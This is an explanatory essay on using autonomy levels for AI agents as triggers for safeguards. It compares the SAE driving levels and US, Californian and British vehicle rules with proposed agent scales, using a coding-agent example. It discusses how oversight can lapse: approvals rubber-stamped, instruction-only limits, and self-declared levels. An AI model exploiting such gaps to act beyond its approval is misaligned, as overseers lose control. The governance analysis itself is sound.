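# Autonomy Levels for AI Agents as Triggers for Precaution

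## What autonomy levels are and what a precautionary trigger needs

An autonomy level is one step on an ordered scale that ranks AI agents by how far they act without a human. At the lowest level, a person directs or approves everything the agent does, while at the highest, the person sets a goal and the agent does the rest. Researchers and companies have proposed many such scales, several of which borrow from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. Some proposals only describe the levels, while others also require developers or deployers to add safeguards before an agent may run at a higher level. Such a requirement is a precautionary trigger, a rule that imposes a stated safeguard once a system reaches a stated level, before anyone has proved harm. Whether such a trigger can work depends heavily on what the levels measure, and the terms are ambiguous enough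 to need some care.

### An agent under two arrangements

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition makes autonomy hard to grade because it requires independence. A system that waited for approval at every step would hardly count as an agent, which would leave the lower end of the scale empty. For grading autonomy, it is better to leave the degree of independence open and define an AI agent as any AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. The agent is then the model, instructions and tools together, as in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng,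 McDonald and Zhang, 2025), so one language model can be part of many agents at different levels of autonomy.

Suppose a software company has a coding agent that can read the repository (the company's source code and its history), edit the code, run the tests and deploy the result to customers. Reading, editing and testing are ordinary now. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces how coding assistants grew from autocomplete into systems that do all three without step-by-step direction. A customer complains that the company's software rounds the tax on invoices the wrong way.

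Under one arrangement, an engineer approves each step. The agent asks to open the billing files, then proposes a change of a few lines, which the engineer reads and accepts. It asks to run the tests, reports that they pass and asks to deploy, and the engineer checks once more before agreeing. Under the other arrangement, the engineer forwards the complaint to the agent and turns to something else. The agent finds the file, writes the fix, runs the tests, deploys and leaves a log. If it has misread the tax rule, a customer may well be the first to notice.

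The company used the same model and tools in both arrangements but changed the agent's autonomy, the extent to which the agent operates without human involvement. Feng and colleagues use nearly this definition, but theirs differs in two important ways. It refers to involvement by the "user", who may be another AI system, so an agent that reports to a supervising program at every step could have low autonomy in their sense even if no human is watching. It also refers to what the agent's design provides for, which can differ from what happens in practice. An agent's declared level is the level that its developer or deployer states, and its exercised autonomy is the independence it shows in actual use. If the engineer in the step-by-step arrangement gets into the habit of approving requests unread, the declared level stays the same but the exercised autonomy moves towards full delegation.

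### What autonomy is not

Capability is what an agent is technically able to do, whatever its operator allows. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil compare such agents to employees who are able to do a task alone but still have to ask first. They also note that an organisation may give a weaker system more freedom if it restricts the task tightly enough.

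Autonomy is not entirely separate from capability, though. In the framework of Zheng and colleagues, reviewers assess an agent's capability first, and the result caps the autonomy they may grant, presumably because there is little sense in leaving an agent to work alone if it cannot plan the job. The organisation then chooses a level within that cap after weighing the possible damage, whether anyone can undo it and who will be accountable for it.

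Agency is the capacity to act, and it depends on the tools and information within reach. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day, unsupervised, in the background of an application. It has very little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has a lot of agency and very little autonomy. Agency overlaps with capability but is distinct from it. If the software company withdraws the deployment password, its coding agent can affect less of the world but still programs as well as before. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add that an extra tool raises agency only when it widens what the agent can accomplish in the task at hand, so a second calculator would not raise it.

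Permission is what an operator authorises an agent to do in a given deployment, including the tools and data it may use. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots that is separate from the TrustX framework with the same acronym, illustrates this with a robot that can run a warehouse autonomously. The robot keeps that capability in a care home, but it is not automatically authorised to work at the same level of autonomy there, because permission depends on the setting, the people in it and the oversight available.

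Permission also differs from autonomy, though many scales blur the two. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) records separately what an agent may take part in and how independently it may proceed. In the step-by-step arrangement, the coding agent has permission to deploy, but not to deploy alone. If the company leaves the deployment password in place and only writes "do not deploy" into the agent's instructions, it has narrowed the agent's permission without reducing its agency, so the safeguard depends on the agent following the instruction.

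### Where graded scales came from

Engineers were grading automation long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Human divers were reaching their depth limits and fully autonomous robots did not exist, so the practical problem was how to divide the work between a person at the surface and a computer. Their ten-level scale runs from the human doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the human.

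Differences between the middle levels of such a scale still matter. A later five-step version by Endsley and Kiris (1995), which MITRE summarises in a review of aviation automation, separates a system that acts once the human concurs from one that acts unless the human vetoes. If the engineer is at lunch when the coding agent proposes a fix, the fix ships only under the veto rule.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out) and grades each one from fully manual to fully automatic. One system can therefore have a different level at each stage. The coding agent might gather the relevant files and diagnose the rounding error by itself, offer three fixes for the engineer to choose from, and have no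 part in deployment. A single scale for the whole system has to average those levels or pick one of them. The choice matters for precaution because a mistake in the last stage reaches customers, while a mistake in the first may only waste an afternoon.

These scales were tools for designers. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help engineers decide which functions to automate and how far. Their main criterion was the effect on the human operator's performance, and their secondary criteria were the automation's reliability and the severity of bad outcomes. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the evidence on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and they question the predictive value of the whole framework. A scale that triggers legal or contractual duties needs more precise levels than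 a design aid, which an engineer can treat as a rough guide, because a company that must pay for an outside audit at level 4 will want to know exactly why its agent is not at level 3.

### Precaution and the case for checkpoints

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. In its best-known form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Applied to autonomy levels, the principle means that whoever builds or deploys an agent must provide safeguards before anyone has proved harm. In much of commerce, restrictions ordinarily follow demonstrated harm.

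The argument for reversing the order is about timing. *ARC* holds that a system at its fourth level can cause harm at scale before intervention is possible. Where that is true, the first proof of danger is the damage itself, so waiting for evidence means accepting the first accident. The argument weakens as harm becomes slower, smaller or easier to undo. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's commits to a source-control repository as reversible, since the old version is still there, and contrast them with control commands sent to a chemical process. The company's agent can make edits that are easy to reverse, but a deployment that has overcharged customers or exposed their data is not. Safin and Balta are right that human approval does not change whether an action can be undone.

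The precautionary principle alone doesn't specify when to act. A developer can sincerely agree that caution is needed and still keep saying it is too early. Autonomy tends to grow in small steps (the agent may now run tests unasked, then merge small fixes, then deploy on weekdays), and no single step seems like enough reason to stop the project. A precautionary trigger therefore needs an identifiable checkpoint, a boundary between autonomy levels that an agent may not cross until the required safeguard is in place. People set the boundary in advance, when less money depends on the decision, and outsiders can see whether an agent has crossed it. The developer also knows what safeguard would be enough to proceed, which a general appeal to caution doesn't specify.

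Safin and Balta describe the same logic at a smaller scale. They use "checkpoint" for a pause at a set step in a workflow, however good the agent's output looks, and contrast it with escalation, where the agent decides when to stop and ask. Escalation is more efficient when it works, but it relies on the same judgement that the pause is meant to check. A developer faces much the same problem when it decides case by case whether its own agent has become autonomous enough to need safeguards.

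Feng and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention makes the result worse in some tasks, for instance when the material is too complex for the user to follow. In those tasks, holding an agent at a lower autonomy level with more checkpoints reduces quality as well as speed. This is a reason to grade the duties, keeping them light at low levels and making them heavy only at the levels where the feared damage could occur. Since the duties would then depend on an agent's level, it matters a great deal that the scale is a good one.

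### Five conditions for a trigger

A level can serve as a precautionary trigger if:

1. a stated duty attaches to it;
2. higher levels carry more of the danger in question;
3. different assessors place the same system at the same level;
4. someone other than the developer can verify the level;
5. somebody detects later changes of level.

Many scales attach no duty to their levels. The five levels of Feng and colleagues, named after the user's role, describe ways of designing an agent but don't require anyone to do anything. Liu and colleagues adopt those levels and add risk tiers with recommended controls. An agent at the top level automatically goes into the high-risk tier. At levels 3 and 4, autonomy only moves a borderline case from low to medium risk, and otherwise the tier depends on the other risk scores. Only the top level is therefore a trigger in the strict sense, since the others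 are just inputs to a calculation.

A precautionary trigger based on autonomy levels needs risk to rise with autonomy. Safin and Balta cite Mitchell and colleagues (2025) for the view that risks to people do rise steadily with autonomy, but Safin and Balta's own examples cast doubt on it. An agent that scans new legislation day and night but can only read and post briefings is highly autonomous and fairly harmless, while one that issues formal notices whenever an official presses a button has little autonomy and considerable power. Feng and colleagues compare a fully autonomous agent that can earn money alone with a less autonomous one that needs a single click of approval. They judge the two about equally risky, although a boundary between their levels would put safeguards on only one of them. The kind of danger also matters. A scale might track the danger of unnoticed errors well but that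 of deliberate misuse badly, since a malicious user will approve every step.

One of Zheng and colleagues' design principles is that criteria should be clear enough for different reviewers, teams and organisations to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems. Even labels differ in meaning between schemes. "A3" means multi-step work under human supervision in their framework, autonomous action within a bounded authority in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, and a system whose misjudgements can do harm over long periods without observation in *ARC*. Schemes are free to number their levels differently. The harder disagreements arise within a single scheme, over words such as "consequential", which marks off the actions that need approval. Suppose the coding agent may merge changes into the main branch without asking, and another program deploys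 that branch every night. Reviewers will disagree about whether merging is consequential, because one will see it as housekeeping and another as delayed deployment.

Autonomy levels need independent verification because two assessors who both rely on the developer's description can agree even if it is wrong. When safeguards cost money, the developer has a motive to declare a low level. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an autonomy certificate, a third-party document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an autonomy case, meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher, and the certifier would run its own private tests. They suggest that the certifier could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a commercial firm. They think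 reading the agent's code would not be enough, because code does not capture how the agent and user interact.

An autonomy level verified in March may be wrong by June. Feng and colleagues would void a certificate when the agent's tools or environment change, and Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess after any change in capabilities, tooling or context. Both rules cover only changes that somebody knows about and reports. Autonomy can also rise without any technical change, as when the engineer tires of the prompts and starts approving deployments without reading them. The agent's specification still matches the one the certifier tested, so only a record of how people use the agent would reveal the change.

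## How the driving levels work and what regulators attached to them

SAE International, an association of engineers, issued the first version of its J3016 standard in January 2014. SAE took most of the scheme from the German Federal Highway Research Institute, which had defined five levels in a 2013 study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE added a sixth level for cars that can drive anywhere. California's rules, adopted in 2026, cite the April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Regulators have been attaching duties to the levels for about ten years, with mixed results, and some of the trouble comes from how the standard defines a level.

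### What a driving level describes

J3016 starts by defining the dynamic driving task as what a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The definition leaves out strategic functions such as choosing a destination or deciding when to travel. A car that drives itself wherever its owner sends it can therefore be at the top level even though it doesn't choose the destination or departure time.

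Watching the road and responding to what happens is called object and event detection and response. A system can hold its lane and keep its distance from the car in front but fail to recognise a mattress in the road, so a person still has to watch for hazards and respond.

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Fallback is the response when the system can't go on driving, because something has failed or because the car is leaving that domain. A person can perform the fallback by taking the wheel. A system that performs it has to bring the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, for example on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

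Five questions then place a feature on the scale:

1. Does the system take over either the steering or the speed control?
2. Does it do both at once?
3. Does it also watch the road and respond?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Does an operational design domain limit where it works?

A feature that gets a yes only on the first question is at Level 1, and each further yes raises it one level, up to Level 4. A feature that does everything without a domain limit is at Level 5.

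| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | User, when needed | Limited |
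| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The levels are based only on sustained driving. Automatic emergency braking can stop a car hard without the driver's input, but it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role, so a car with no other automation is at Level 0. Each feature has its own level. The same car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment depends on which one is switched on.

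A driving level means little without the domain. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads and bad weather needs much better technology. SAE International acknowledges that it collapsed two separate dimensions, the division of labour and the domain, into one scale for simplicity. It therefore wants people to describe a feature by level and domain together, a pair it calls a usage specification. It also classes the levels as nominal rather than ordinal, so Level 4 is not "better" or more sophisticated than Level 3. A regulator that imposes more duties at higher levels is therefore assuming a ranking that SAE's scale does not provide.

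### The step from Level 2 to Level 3

Most of the legal consequences depend on the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and respond to events the system can't recognise. A Level 2 system may still detect many events itself, and can brake for a car that cuts in. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within its domain, and the person stops being the driver.

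SAE International calls that person the fallback-ready user, who must respond when the system signals for help and must also notice an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. The standard compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching the alarm. If a Level 3 traffic-jam feature meets a crash scene that it can't get past, it alerts the user to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4 the user may be asleep, because the system will stop the car by itself if nobody responds.

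A good Level 2 car and a Level 3 car may look identical to other drivers for an hour. They differ in whether the driver or the system is responsible for noticing a hazard such as a mattress in the road, which the manufacturer decides through the car's design and instructions. A Level 2 system can also improve a lot without changing level, as long as the driver still has to watch for the rare event it misses. Drivers have less reason to watch as the system improves, and J3016 recommends monitoring them, mainly at Levels 2 and 3, to counter over-reliance.

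Consulting a human does not by itself lower the level. In another of SAE International's examples, a driverless Level 4 car stops in front of a large object and contacts a remote assistant, who sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to drive on. The car is still at Level 4 because it does all the driving and had already stopped safely. If the company relied on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, the feature would be at Level 3. The level depends on whether safety relies on the person, not on how often the system contacts someone for advice. Scales for AI agents that count approvals or questions therefore don't measure whether safety relies on a person.

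### Levels that manufacturers assign

SAE International describes J3016 as descriptive and informative rather than normative, so the standard imposes no requirements, and its use is voluntary. If a feature doesn't meet the definition of Level 4, that doesn't make it unsafe or "non-compliant". One of the standard's stated purposes, however, is to answer questions of scope for legislators. The drafters expected them to use the levels to define which vehicles a law covers, and left it to them to decide what duties the law imposes.

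J3016 defines the roles of human and machine by how a feature is designed, even when the person doesn't perform their role. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, and the feature is still at Level 3. In the terms used for AI agents, J3016 has declared levels but no measure of exercised autonomy, which is how much a system does on its own in actual use.

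SAE International's standard states, under the heading "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured", that no complete set of tests can conclusively identify or verify a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level to express what it intends, using its own knowledge of the feature's design, development and testing. The standard includes a flow diagram for choosing a level but warns that nobody can answer the diagram's questions empirically. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at that level even if it meets a road it can't handle, and a test driver's supervision doesn't turn a prototype designed for Level 4 into a Level 2 feature.

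This makes sense for a vocabulary meant mainly to tell people what their role is. If every failure changed the level, drivers could never know whether they were supposed to be watching. It is awkward for a precautionary trigger, because the company that would bear the duty also determines the level that triggers it. The company can't assign just any level, though, because evidence of how it has arranged the roles can contradict its label, as in the remote fallback example. A regulator could look for such evidence in owner's manuals, engineering documents and the staffing of a remote operations centre. If SAE International is right, though, it can't settle the matter on a test track.

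SAE International also advises against the word "autonomous". In robotics the word once meant having the ability and authority to decide independently, but people came to use it to mean "automated". SAE objects that this broad use obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication with outside systems, in which case it should be called cooperative. In law, autonomy means self-government, which doesn't describe even the most advanced driving system, because it obeys its users' commands. SAE adds that some people reserve the word for Level 5, while some state laws apply it from Level 3 up. The concern about outside dependence also applies to AI agents, since an agent can operate without human involvement and still depend on another company's model.

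### From federal guidance to crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, adopted the SAE levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016. Under the policy, NHTSA asked companies with Level 3, 4 or 5 systems to send it a letter on how they had handled fifteen safety topics. Manufacturers were to classify their own systems under the SAE definitions, and NHTSA would review each classification and tell the manufacturer if it disagreed. The letters were voluntary, so a disagreement carried no penalty in itself. NHTSA replaced the policy with new voluntary guidance a year later.

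In June 2021, the federal regulator NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with SAE Level 2 driver assistance or Level 3 to 5 automated driving systems (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles*, 2021). The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect on 16 June 2025. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years.

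The order sorts the six SAE levels into three groups. Levels 0 and 1 carry no duty, Level 2 carries a duty to report certain crashes, and Levels 3 to 5 carry a heavier one. A 2026 notice from NHTSA sets a five-day deadline for reporting some crashes and adds monthly reports of other crashes for vehicles with automated driving systems. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the criteria, *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026), a crash can count if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This covers crashes in which the system hands control back just before impact, which would otherwise be attributed to the driver.

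The 2025 amendment widened the gap in crash reporting requirements between Level 2 and the levels above it. Hawkins, in *Trump updates Biden's robo-car crash reporting rule to benefit Tesla*, reported that NHTSA had dropped the requirement to report some Level 2 crashes. This made the Level 2 label more advantageous for companies with many Level 2 cars on the road, such as Tesla.

Companies have also misclassified their systems. According to NHTSA, under earlier versions of the order they reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and the agency has been working with them to correct the data. Some of these errors may come from confusing the systems a car has with the one in use. NHTSA's own charts used to sort crashes by whether the car was equipped with an automated driving system, and now sort them by the type of system engaged before the crash. Still, these companies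 were classifying their own products under a detailed published standard. AI developers applying a newer and vaguer scale are unlikely to do better.

The order requires reports only after a car has crashed, so it isn't really a precautionary trigger. A regulator could use those reports as evidence about risk at different levels when designing one.

### California's permits

California's duties apply before any harm occurs. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has long required permits for automated vehicles, and it adopted a thorough revision of the rules on 28 April 2026. The revision also lifted a ban on automated vehicles over 10,001 pounds, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an "autonomous vehicle" as one at SAE Level 3, 4 or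 5, and prohibits operating one in autonomous mode on public roads except as the rules permit. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is therefore a full checkpoint, since a vehicle above it needs permission before it can drive itself on public roads.

To test on public roads with a driver, a manufacturer must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. It must first test the vehicles under controlled conditions that simulate each intended operational design domain. The test drivers must be its employees, contractors or designees, and it must certify their competence to the California DMV. It must also identify every vehicle and its software version, and describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It may not charge passengers. Testing without a driver requires a separate permit. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*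 (2018), manufacturers seeking that permit had to certify that their vehicles met the description of Level 4 or 5.

A manufacturer needs a third permit to sell or operate the vehicles outside a testing programme. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires at least 50,000 test miles throughout the intended domain for ordinary vehicles. Heavy commercial vehicles need 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without, a large part of which may be driven in other states. The manufacturer must also certify that the vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside their domain.

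The evidence applicants report differs by level. Applicants with Level 3 features report the previous year's system failures that affected driving, while applicants at Levels 4 and 5 report immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. The difference reflects what happens when the system can't keep driving. At Level 3 the likely problem is a failure that returns the driving to a person, and at Level 4 it is a car that has stopped safely by its system's standards but is blocking the road. Much of the rest depends on whether the vehicle needs a driver. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that reporting duties vary with this and with the type of permit.

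The department also changed what manufacturers must report. They used to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automated mode was switched off, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. A cautious company whose drivers took over early would have looked worse than a careless one. The new reports cover only takeovers that follow a system failure.

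California's rules also provide for some changes after approval. A manufacturer with a driverless testing permit must apply for a modification before it makes the vehicle capable of operating at a different SAE level, on a new type of road or in a new area, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). Once the vehicles are in use, the department can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue notices of noncompliance, which manufacturers must answer within 72 hours.

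All these duties start at Level 3, so the manufacturer of a Level 2 feature needs none of the permits, however much of the driving the feature does.

### Tesla and the Level 2 label

In October 2020 Tesla gave selected customers a beta version of software it called "Full Self-Driving". The software steered, braked and turned on city streets while the customer supervised. According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), the DMV had been pressing Tesla about its technology since late 2019 and had reminded the company that it had no permit to deploy autonomous vehicles. The DMV now wanted to know whether Tesla was testing without a required permit.

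Tesla lawyer Eric Williams answered that the city-streets feature "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability", in a statement quoted in Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2*. Axios reported that Tesla, in a letter of November 2020, listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. In a December letter reproduced in The Deep Dive, Williams wrote that Tesla expected no changes that would shift the whole driving task to the system, so the final release would still be at Level 2.

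At Level 3 or above, Tesla would have needed a testing permit and certified test drivers, and it could not simply have given a prototype to its customers. Having a human at the wheel would not have exempted it, because under the earlier California rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a vehicle was in autonomous mode if the technology performed the driving task "with or without a natural person actively supervising". The requirements therefore depended on whether the software performed the whole task or left part of it to the driver. To judge this, the department relied heavily on what Tesla told it.

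In January 2021, however, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly told investors he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. On 9 March, Tesla's director of Autopilot software told DMV officials that Musk's claim did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2, according to the department's memo of the meeting, which The Verge quoted.

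Critics focused on the danger. After videos of the cars circulated, State Senator Lena Gonzalez, who chaired the California Senate's transportation committee, asked the DMV whether the beta trials put the public at risk, though she noted that she could not vouch for the videos. In January 2022 Hawkins reported that the DMV was "revisiting" its view that the beta fell outside its rules, after safety advocates and regulators objected to customers testing the software on public roads.

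J3016 supports a more precise argument than the videos do. Under the standard, a prototype designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. If Tesla was developing this software into a car that needs no driver, its customers were test drivers and it needed a permit. Tesla could reply that it intended this particular feature to be Level 2 and to remain so. Both arguments fit the standard and differ only over what Tesla intended. Its lawyer and its software director described one intention and its chief executive another, and J3016 has no rule for deciding whose counts. I think the Level 2 label was defensible in 2020, given the long list of things the software couldn't detect. But the department had little to check that label against except more statements from the company.

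Only the advertising part of the dispute reached a formal decision. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding that Tesla's terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). The announcement describes the features as driver assistance, so the department penalized Tesla for the names without changing the Level 2 classification. It let Tesla pause the decision by taking corrective steps, and Insurance Journal reported that Tesla avoided a halt to its California sales.

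California DMV's 2026 rules make the department less dependent on the manufacturer's word. The rules define an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. The department may use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle qualifies, including demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media sources. On a natural reading, an executive's public promises could now count as evidence of the goal. But the rules don't mention Tesla, and their wording is open to dispute. The 2025 draft applied the phrase about goals to operation without human monitoring, while the final text requires that the vehicle "is capable" of such operation and mentions the goal only in the next sentence. A company whose drivers must watch the road could therefore argue that its vehicles still fall outside the definition.

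### The British test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the SAE numbers. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it was designed or adapted to travel autonomously using a feature, and if it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government then decides whether to authorise the vehicle, and each authorisation names a company responsible for how it drives.

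The boundary roughly matches the one between Levels 2 and 3, since both depend on whether a person has to watch. Above it, the Act has two classes instead of three levels. Some features need a "user-in-charge", who must be ready to take over when the vehicle signals, and others need nobody. While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives, so an authorisation changes the legal position of the person in the seat as well as the manufacturer's.

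The larger departure is that the Act requires capability as well as intention, and a public authority judges both, whereas under J3016 the manufacturer's intention settles the level. The safety principles behind that judgement must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A manufacturer could still stay out of the regime by requiring drivers to watch the road, as Tesla did in California. But the Act would limit its marketing, by letting the government reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles and making it an offence to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well officials can judge capability in advance.

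### Where the driving analogy stops

Every SAE level covers the same task of steering, watching the road and responding, and the levels differ only in how they divide it between person and machine. It is therefore clear what it means for a system to perform the whole task. An AI agent's work has no such fixed boundary. When the coding agent in the earlier example corrects the rounding of tax on invoices, the task may or may not include finding out which customers overpaid, deciding on refunds and telling the tax authority. Two assessors who draw the boundary differently will assign different levels to the same agent. J3016 also excludes the choice of destination from the driving task, but choosing intermediate goals is a large part of what makes an agent autonomous.

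A driving system also has a bounded domain, and Level 3 and 4 features must be designed to detect its limits and not operate outside them. Sensors can check speed, weather and type of road. The coding agent's surroundings are other programs, documents and people, any of which can change without notice. Its operator can create something like an operational design domain through permissions, such as access to one repository and no deployment password. A written instruction not to deploy would not meet the standard California sets for vehicles, which must be incapable of driving themselves outside their domain.

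The fallback may be the hardest part of the driving levels to apply to AI agents. A car that can't continue can nearly always stop, and stopping on the shoulder is usually safer than driving with a failed sensor. An agent that stops halfway through moving billing records to a new database may leave the company with two incomplete sets. Restoring a backup helps if there is one, but it doesn't recall invoices customers have already received. Many agents have no general equivalent of the minimal risk condition, so someone would have to define one for each job before a Level 4 label could mean what it means for cars.

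Handing the task to a person also works differently for AI agents than for cars. SAE International requires the fallback-ready user to be properly qualified, which for a car means roughly a licensed and attentive driver, who can see most of what matters through the windscreen. An engineer who takes over after an agent has made two hundred edits may need a day to understand them. The engineer usually has that day, since software problems seldom need a response within seconds, but if the agent has already deployed its mistake, customers keep paying the wrong amount in the meantime.

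These differences are matters of degree. An agent that matches incoming payments to invoices on a copy of the accounts has one task, a bounded domain and a good fallback, because it can discard the copy. A scale modelled on J3016 could describe it quite well. Such a scale fits less well as an operator adds tools and leaves the goal more open, which is also when people are most likely to want a trigger for precaution.

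## How scales for AI agents define their levels

AI agents have no single fixed task, as self-driving cars do, that a scale could divide between a person and a machine, so each scale defines its levels by something else. Some use the user's role, some use which actions need a person's approval, and others use the scope of the work or the system's ability. The same agent can therefore be near the bottom of one scale and at the top of another.

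### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role that it leaves to its user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent must ask | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | User, with the agent acting on request | Before any action the user hasn't requested | The whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Both | On the shared plan, and when something blocks it | Editing the agent's work and taking over at any point |
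| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with the user's comments | Mostly the agent | When it needs the user's expertise or preferences, or is blocked | Pausing the agent and requesting changes |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Agent | When it is blocked, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | Approving or rejecting, and setting in advance what needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Agent | Never | Reading the logs and using an emergency off switch |

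The paper describes one agent at all five levels to show that the user's role can change while everything else stays fixed. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user always wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request. At Level 5, the agent returns a finished report with its own data analysis.

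The same levels can apply to the coding agent with the tax-rounding complaint. At Level 1 the engineer looks for the fault and asks the agent to explain a function or write a line. At Level 2 the engineer works out the tax rule while the agent writes the tests, which the engineer can take over at any time. At Level 3 the agent plans and writes the fix but asks the engineer how the company rounds tax in each country. At Level 4 it chooses a rounding rule by itself and asks only for permission to deploy the fix, and at Level 5 it deploys the fix without asking.

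The user loses a different kind of control at each boundary. A Level 3 agent may have no mechanism for a direct takeover, so an engineer who spots a mistake has to message the agent and wait for a correction. A Level 4 agent asks narrower questions. In the research example, the Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while the Level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. An open question can bring out something the agent doesn't know, such as an exception in the tax rules, but a request for confirmation does so only if the engineer already suspects a problem.

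Feng and colleagues classified systems using public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the coding agent Devin at Level 4. Their two Level 5 examples, Voyager and The AI Scientist, were research projects.

Their scale doesn't clearly classify an agent that does all the planning but needs approval for every action. In the step-by-step arrangement, the coding agent works out what to do next and the engineer approves each action. The approvals fit Level 1, where an agent may suggest an action but can't execute it until the user agrees. But at Level 1 the user also does the planning, which here is the agent's job. A Level 4 agent makes its own plans, and its user can specify in advance which actions need approval, which could be all of them. One certifier could therefore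 reasonably issue the agent a Level 1 autonomy certificate and another a Level 4 certificate.

### Choosing a level and being able to work at it

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can choose how far an agent acts alone even when its capabilities and environment are fixed. They contrast this view with earlier frameworks, which they read as making powerful capabilities useful only at the higher levels of autonomy.

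*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) defines levels that rise as the user provides less input and the developers write less of the code. An agent whose model chooses its next step would therefore rank above a program that runs a fixed sequence, even if neither consults anyone.

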